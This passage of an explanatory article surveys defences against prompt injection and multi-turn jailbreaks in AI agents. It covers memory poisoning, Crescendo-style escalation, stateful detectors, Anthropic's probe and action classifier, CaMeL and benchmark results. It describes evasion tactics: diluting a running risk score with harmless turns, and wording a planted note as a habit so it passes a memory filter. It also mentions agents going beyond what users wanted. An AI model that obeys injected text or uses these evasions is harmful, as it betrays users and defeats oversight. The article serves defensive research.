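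A standard injection from AgentDojo got into memory about as often but changed later behaviour at most 17% of the time. It wasn't written to match a future request, so the agents seldom retrieved it. The explicit commands that existing detectors catch best may therefore be a small part of the danger to memory.

The same ambiguity affects agents without memory. In their survey of injection defences, Wang and colleagues tested eight on tasks where the agent must act on what it reads, such as following a configuration file. None combined strong protection with useful work and speed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports a similar conflict for memory. Saving and retrieving notes eagerly makes agents better at long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

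### Conversations that escalate

Combination and delay also matter within a single conversation. Two kinds of jailbreak from 2024 relied on accumulated text. Many-shot attacks filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and Crescendo attacks started with innocent questions and escalated gradually. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) cites a finding that Crescendo broke most models of the time in under five turns.

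It isn't clear that the build-up itself was what worked. Another study that Corll cites found that attacks over several turns succeed about as often as retrying a single-turn attack. The success rate after k attempts followed

S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck)

which rises quickly at first and levels off at A. If this is right, a filter should look for persistence as much as for escalation. There is little direct evidence on how the newest models respond to slow escalation. Franco's tests on Claude models come closest, but the attacks that succeeded there usually needed only one or two rewrites, which looks more like retrying than like gradual escalation.

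*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines a conversation as accumulating risk if it is harmful as a whole, each turn scores below the filter's threshold on its own, and a stateful detector would score the conversation above its own threshold. A stateful detector carries information from one turn to the next, so it can take the history into account.

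### The cost of rescanning

The simplest stateful detector rescans the whole conversation after every turn. With m tokens per turn, n turns cost

m × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. For 100 turns of 1,000 tokens, that comes to 5.05 million, against 100,000 for scanning only the new text. At 200 turns the totals are 20.1 million and 200,000.

How much text a detector must reprocess at each new turn depends on its architecture. A language model that reads from left to right can store its work on earlier turns and reuse it, but an encoder such as DeBERTa generally can't, because each new token may change how it represents the earlier ones. A detector can also process less text if the conversation is first condensed into a single short text. One such method that Corll describes used 94.6% fewer tokens and still caught 93.8% of attacks.

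It is much cheaper to keep only a running score, as *SafeDream* (2026) does. The detector estimates the risk of each turn and converts it to log-odds, Λₜ = log(risk / (1 − risk)). It then updates a total:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Here κ is the average log-odds of harmless turns, and the detector raises an alarm when the total G reaches a limit A. Suppose κ is −3, a risk of about 5%, and A is 5. A turn with a risk of 12% has log-odds of about −2, so it adds 1 to the total. Five such turns in a row raise an alarm, although none looks very suspicious alone. When the total is high but still below the limit, *SafeDream* runs a further check that takes more computation.

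An attacker can lower a running total of suspicion scores by mixing in harmless turns. Chance can also push the total over the limit in a long harmless conversation, particularly if κ, the amount subtracted each turn, exactly equals the average score for harmless turns. Keeping a total avoids rescanning earlier turns, but the total contains none of their content, so the detector can't use it to piece together a request split across them.

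### False alarms over a conversation

False alarms accumulate when a system checks every turn and stops at the first alarm, as they do when it splits a document into segments and checks each one. If each harmless turn has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others, the system stops 18% of harmless conversations within 20 turns and 63% within 100.

Averaging the scores avoids this but hides persistence. Corll points out that a conversation in which every turn scores 0.5 has an average of 0.5, however long it lasts, so with a threshold of 0.7 the user could go on attacking forever. The alternative that Corll proposes needs no language model. It matches each turn against lists of suspicious phrases and calculates

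score = highest turn + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (categories matched − 1)

with extra points for repeated or steadily rising attempts. Four turns of 0.5 in one category now score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the filter blocks the conversation. One turn of 0.3 among four scores about 0.41 and passes.

The filter flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations and caught 90.8% of attacks. But Corll had assembled most of the attacks from sentences in the same categories that the filter looks for. It caught none of the conversations that escalated in innocent language, because they contained no phrases for it to match.

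*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee. The developer collects n known attacks and chooses the share γ to stop before the first harmful answer. The method then looks for the most lenient threshold that stops at least γ(n + 1) of them in time. With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, it must stop at least 55. The threshold will then also stop at least 90% of new attacks in time, on average, provided that they resemble the known ones. When the test included only strategies missing from the known attacks, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

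The guarantee limits missed attacks but not false alarms, so a system that ends every conversation immediately would satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how many attacks succeeded when Conf-Guard stopped 5% of harmless conversations. Between 3% and 13% of attacks written by a language model succeeded. For attacks written by people, the success rate was 20% against an ordinary assistant and 47% against one set up to comply easily.

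Including the conversation history can help or hurt a detector. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector on the same conversations with and without the user's earlier messages. Including them cut false alarms by more than half and slightly reduced misses. But when Zhang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 the history, it missed 43% to 73% of the machine-written attacks, up from 22% to 48% without the history at the same false positive rate. The extra text may have diluted the harmful part.

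| Detector and test | Harmless conversations stopped or flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Corll's formula, attacks built from known phrases | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| Conf-Guard, machine-written attacks | 5% | 3% to 13% |
| Conf-Guard, human-written attacks | 5% | 20% to 47% |
| *Contrastive Prototype Structures*, each turn alone | 51.2% | 6.3% |
| *Contrastive Prototype Structures*, with history | 22.0% | 4.2% |

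The last two rows appear to come from a small test, since the percentages fit a set of 82 harmless conversations. They also show how much calibration matters, because the basic classifier in that study flagged every harmless conversation at its fixed threshold. *THRD* (2026), a paper on another stateful defence, warns that an oversensitive single-turn score passes its false alarms on to every later stage.

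Test data can also make a stateful detector look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues found that every attack in the public CoSafe dataset had three user turns and every harmless conversation had one, so counting turns separated them perfectly. They built test sets in which attacks and harmless conversations had the same number of turns. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of almost 1 on their machine-written set, but this fell to 0.695 on human-written attacks. Another guardrail, Qwen3Guard, stayed at 0.997.

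### Checking notes twice

A memory system can check a note when saving it, while the source is still available. It can check again when retrieving the note, when it also has the user's new request and so can judge what the note would do.

Torres and colleagues combined the two in a defence called AM-Sentry. The middle of its three levels shows how hard it is to write a good rule for saving. A language model scores each note's usefulness u, trustworthiness r, type t and origin o between 0 and 1. The software then calculates

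U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t × (1 − o)

and saves the note if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, a workflow 0.7, a preference 0.5 and a fact 0. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2.

As an instruction from an untrusted email, the designer's note has V = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the software rejects it. An attacker can lower the score by describing a habit instead of giving an order. The note then gets 0.56 as a workflow or 0.4 as a preference, and it passes if it seems useful enough.

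At the strictest level, one model assesses directly whether the note could change the agent's behaviour, for example by redirecting messages, and rejects it if the risk is too high. A second model then checks for signs that the note manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, this level let through 15% of the polite attacks on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, it let through 77%, apparently because the model couldn't handle the long checklist.

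The check at retrieval removes notes that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions from an untrusted source. Together with the strictest check at saving, it cut the average attack success rate to below 12% on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama. In a simulated working week, the defence lowered answer accuracy scores by at most about 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

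Other filters can do far more damage to memory. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a standard perplexity filter cut accuracy on harmless tasks from 94% to 61% and hardly reduced the attacks. Even an accurate filter can delete something important. If the designer's accountant really had changed address, the true note would look much like the false one, and if the filter rejected it, her invoices would go to the old address.

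### Labels, expiry and review

AM-Sentry labels each note by trust, risk and type, and the check at retrieval can use these labels. The labels have to carry over when the assistant writes a new note from old ones. A cautious rule would give the new note the lowest trust level among its sources, but then the designer's checklist would count as untrusted because of one line. Labelling each line separately would be better, though it takes more storage and a summariser that records where each line came from. None of these studies tests whether labels are kept through repeated summarising.

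Setting an expiry date on stored notes limits how long a false one can do harm. Yang and colleagues found that, in longer runs covering several kinds of work, the attack's effect faded over time with four of the five memory systems. With Letta, the attack still affected about 15% of sessions more than 30 sessions later. A fixed expiry date would end that effect, but it would also delete preferences the user wants to keep, and a copy of the false note with a newer date would outlast the original.

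Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, they can view and delete individual memories or turn memory off. This leaves the decision to users, who know which memories are true, but they have to think to check, and they can easily skim past a planted memory that is worded as one of their own habits. Showing the source beside each memory would help a lot.

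Here is what each measure would probably do about the designer's invoices.

| Measure | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Detector for attack wording | Misses it. The email contains an ordinary remark about accounts. |
| AM-Sentry, middle level | Stops it in session 1 only if the model classes the note as an instruction |
| AM-Sentry, strictest level | Stops it in session 1, because the note would redirect her messages |
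| Running risk score | Misses it. No turn looks riskier than the last. |
| Expiry after three weeks | Deletes the first note, but the checklist from session 2 is newer and survives |
| User review | Stops it if she looks before session 3 and notices the address |
| Check at retrieval, using labels | Stops it in session 3 if the checklist kept the printing firm's label |

The best time to stop the injected instruction is the first session, when the assistant still has the email and can ask the designer whether she copies her invoices to that address. She could answer immediately. If the assistant asked about every note, she would soon start approving them without reading them, so it should ask only about notes that come from outside and affect where money or private information goes.

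## What filters add in deployed systems

A product's attack success rate doesn't show how much its filter contributes, because most products have several defences. A low rate might come from the filter, from training that taught the model to ignore injected instructions, or from limits on what the system can do. To separate their effects, a company has to run the same attacks with and without each defence.

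Anthropic published such a test in November 2025 for Claude's Chrome extension, which reads web pages and acts on them for the user. An automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The safeguards were classifiers that scan untrusted content for injected instructions, and an intervention that adjusts Claude's behaviour when the classifiers find any. The table shows the attack success rate.

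| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards reduced attack success by 80% to 86% on every model, while switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without safeguards reduced it by only 42%. But the old safeguards lowered attack success on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so that drop could be chance.

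Anthropic improved both the classifiers and the intervention, so the table doesn't show which change mattered more. Anthropic also didn't report a false positive rate with these results, so the improved safeguards may flag more harmless pages than the old ones.

### Auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, and many stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that replaces most of the requests with two automatic checks:

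1. A probe scans what the agent reads, such as files, web pages and the output of commands. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning and passes the text on.
2. The agent reads the text, with any warning, and chooses an action.
3. A separate classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether the user authorised that action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not what the agent read or how the agent explained itself.
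4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks a person.

The probe is the filter here, and it only flags, so an agent that ignores the warning can still obey the injected instruction.

The action classifier protects against injections differently. Suppose a file contains an instruction to upload the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier never reads the file, so the instruction can't influence its decision. It sees only that the agent is about to send out passwords, which the user didn't ask it to do. But the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

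Anthropic reports error rates for the action classifier but not for the probe. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Most of those 52 cases involved no attacker, only an agent that was trying to help. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged that the user had agreed to it.

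In August 2026 an outside researcher still managed to compromise an agent running in auto mode.

### What the probe adds to a stronger model

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of the probe without the action classifier. Shade, an automated attacker built by the AI security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table covers models that were allowed to reason in writing before acting.

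| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probe | With probe | Scenarios broken at least once, no probe | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 | 15 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 | 11 |

Opus 5 without the probe resisted these attacks better than Opus 4.8 with it, so the newer model made more difference than the filter in this test. Part of that gap may be because Shade developed its attacks on earlier models and reused them on the new ones.

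The share of the protection attributed to the probe depends on the order in which changes are made. Suppose a company upgrades from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and adds the probe, and attack success falls from 7.03% to 0.18%. If the company changes the model first, the model accounts for 6.47 percentage points of the drop and the probe for 0.38. If it adds the probe first, the probe accounts for 4.94 points and the model for 1.91. The ratios vary less, since in either order the new model divides the success rate by about 12 and the probe divides it by about 3.

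The probe's effect also varies by model and task. It hardly changed the attack success rate for Mythos 5. When agents operated a computer through its screen, the probe reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of the 14 computer scenarios with or without the probe.

### Zero successes in the browser

The system card's best-known result comes from 129 browser scenarios in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Professional attackers wrote the injections, and each scenario allowed ten attempts. A program checked whether each attack had achieved its goal.

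| Model, with reasoning | No safeguards: attempts that succeeded | No safeguards: scenarios broken | Auto mode: attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% |

In these tests, the safeguards provided most of the protection for the weaker models. Mythos 5 resisted almost every attack in the coding test but followed nearly a third of those in the browser test, and auto mode stopped them all.

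These zeros don't measure the filter alone, because auto mode combines the probe with the action classifier. Without safeguards, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If the classifier missed 5.7% of them, as it did in the test of artificial data theft, it would let through roughly three without any help from the probe. For Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives 23 successes, but only one occurred. Either the probe stopped many of the others or the classifier did better in this test than in the earlier one. Cowork runs the probe even for users who leave auto mode off. Anthropic didn't include that setting in the browser test, though it would have settled the question by measuring the probe without the classifier.

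The true success rate could also be above zero, even though all 1,290 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.23%. But ten attempts on the same scenario are probably not independent. If each scenario is counted once instead, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

### Text that the user pastes

Later Claude models have improved further in tests of this kind. Anthropic reported on September 1 that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported in the Opus 5.5 system card that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

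The same summary warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes this warning and reports finding no figure for how much worse the model is.

A reviewer who uploads a paper may face different risks from one who pastes its text into the chat box. An agent that opens the uploaded file receives the text as tool output, which Anthropic says the probe checks. Pasted text is part of the user's message, so such a probe may never scan it.

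Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, recommends marking pasted text in user messages, which an application can do if it detects when someone pastes. But people often paste a document and type a request in the same message, and if the application marks the request too, the model may treat it as part of the document.

### Figures that can't be compared

Published attack success rates look alike but count different things. Here are three for Claude Opus 4.5 alone.

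| Test | Attack success | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test | 8.0% | Attacks by a program with 100 attempts per environment, no safeguards |
| Gray Swan benchmark, as reported by The Decoder | 4.7%, 33.6% or 63% | Chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 100 attempts with strong attacks |
| Public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues | 0.5% | All attempts by human contestants, including poor ones |

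The Gray Swan figures, which The Decoder reported, show how much the results depend on the number of attempts. They are a poor baseline for later Claude models because Anthropic has since switched from the Gray Swan benchmark to a harder, more varied one.

A filter's measured benefit also depends on whether success is counted per attempt or over many attempts. In the coding test with Opus 4.8, the probe cut successful attempts by 70% but broken scenarios by only 35%. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The per-attempt rate is relevant to a company that expects one stranger's email, but the rate over many attempts better measures the risk from a determined attacker.

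Comparisons between companies are even harder. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but reached other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include a filter. Any hidden filters would have helped the competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead, but the figures don't measure how well anyone's filter works. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable because contestants had developed some of the attacks on that model.

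Other companies publish less about how much each layer contributes. Google's 2025 description of its defences for Gemini lists training against attacks, classifiers, reminders to the model about the user's task, removal of suspicious links, confirmation of risky actions and notices to users. Microsoft's description from the same year includes spotlighting, a detector called Prompt Shields and fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out. Neither description gives attack success rates with and without each layer.

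Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, released its detector BrowseSafe in 2025 with a test of how accurately it labels web pages. The results for its successor, BrowseSafe-Guard, are also for labelling accuracy. They include a false positive rate, which Anthropic's browser figures lack. But they can't be compared with Anthropic's 1.4%, because labelling accuracy doesn't show how many of the missed attacks the browser's model would have followed.

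### Comparing defences on the same agents

Independent researchers can compare defences under the same conditions, but they usually can't include the ones inside commercial products. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run shell commands. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, and 56 attacks hidden in places like file names, documentation and error messages. Across 19 models without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. GPT-5 followed 26.3% of the attacks and still completed 94.3% of the users' tasks, so many users would have noticed nothing wrong.

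Nguyen and colleagues compared defences by testing five models with 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, replacing flagged text with a placeholder | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, doing the same | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing whatever the agent reads | About 42% |
| Delimiters that state where each text came from | About 26% |
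| Telling the agent to obey only the user's bracketed request, with a reminder at every step | 14.3% |

The two filters did badly, but both look for harmful content, and a request to change a setting in a configuration file is not harmful in that sense. The result doesn't show that a detector trained on injections would do as badly.

The repeated instruction did surprisingly well for a defence that takes so few resources, but its effect on ordinary work varied. Under attack, task completion rose by 42 percentage points with one small Gemini model and fell by 17 with Gemma 3 12B. The attacks were also fixed, and adaptive attacks have beaten other prompt-only defences. Training the model was effective too. On a broader set of tasks, Meta's SecAlign training reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

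These rates don't predict how a commercial product would perform. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models inside Claude Code and Codex, only 22% worked again. The software around a model can matter as much as any named defence. The benchmark also counts an attack as successful if a judge model decides that it influenced the agent, whereas Anthropic's browser test required the attack to achieve its goal.

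### Limiting actions instead

Some researchers think that a secure system shouldn't depend on recognising attacks at all. They would stop untrusted text from triggering a consequential action, whatever a filter says about it. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
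2. A second model reads the documents and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an amount. It can't use any tools.
3. The software that runs the program labels each piece of data with its source.
4. Before an action such as sending an email, the software checks those labels against fixed rules.

In the designer's invoice example, the planning model would never read the printing firm's email, so the email couldn't add a step to the program. If the program did take an address from the email, the label would show its source, and a rule could require the designer's approval before the program sent anything. These protections don't depend on how the attacker words the email.

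The protection comes from ordinary software, like the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, so it holds even if the second model is completely fooled. This is its main advantage over both a filter and auto mode's action classifier, which is a language model and makes mistakes.

The design has drawbacks. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without them. Someone has to write the rules for each tool and keep them up to date. If the rules often require approval, users may approve without reading, as Claude Code's users seem to do. Some useful requests also don't fit the design. A user who says "do what this email asks" wants the steps to come from untrusted text, and a planning model that can't read the email can't plan them.

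In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues added such limits to existing agents, using a simplified version of CaMeL's checks and an adaptation of Progent, a related system that allows an agent only the actions its task requires. The agents did everything through free-form shell commands, so the checks had to determine what each command would do. Neither system reduced attacks measurably. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell only from 46.5% to 43.0% with either system, while task completion fell from 54.0% to 31.5% with the CaMeL-style checks and to 17.0% with Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Progent raised attack success from 6.5% to 27.1%.

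Nguyen and colleagues limit these conclusions to their own adaptations, which left out much of CaMeL, including the separate planning model. But many agents now work through a shell, because one tool that can do anything is convenient. Rules are much easier to write for a "send email" tool than for a line of code that might send an email among other things.

### When the harm is in the answer

Limits on actions help little against the sentence planted in the reviewer's paper, because writing a review is what she asked the assistant to do. Under CaMeL, the planning model would write a program to read the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and show them to her. The second model would then read the paper, including the planted sentence, and might leave out a weakness. The program would still run as planned and break no rules. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from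 what CaMeL is meant to prevent, and give a false summary of an email as an example.

Auto mode's action classifier would have nothing to block either, because the user authorised the review. Only the probe and the model's own training would be left to stop the planted sentence from influencing it. The same is true when planted text leads to a biased summary of a contract or a flattering assessment of a job applicant.

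We can learn almost nothing about these cases from the published product figures. Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which covers irreversible actions such as leaking private data, deleting files and moving money. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to review papers, screen résumés and do similar work on long documents, attacks succeeded 61% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder text is to protect. Still, the 61% figure is more relevant to someone choosing an assistant to review papers.

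### Whether the problem can be solved

The Decoder suggested in July that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser, but noted that the zero result holds only with auto mode on. It contrasted this with OpenAI's acknowledgment in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which people reduce but never eliminate. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

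These positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic measured how often particular attackers succeeded, and that rate has fallen quickly. OpenAI and David C are talking about a guarantee, which no measured rate can provide. Guarantees are possible for some actions if a system like CaMeL controls them, but nobody has one for what a model writes after reading a hostile document.

The difference matters most where a single failure could do serious harm. An error rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can empty a company's bank account. David C advises developers to design for the risk that remains after every defence is in place. He writes that if a system can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.
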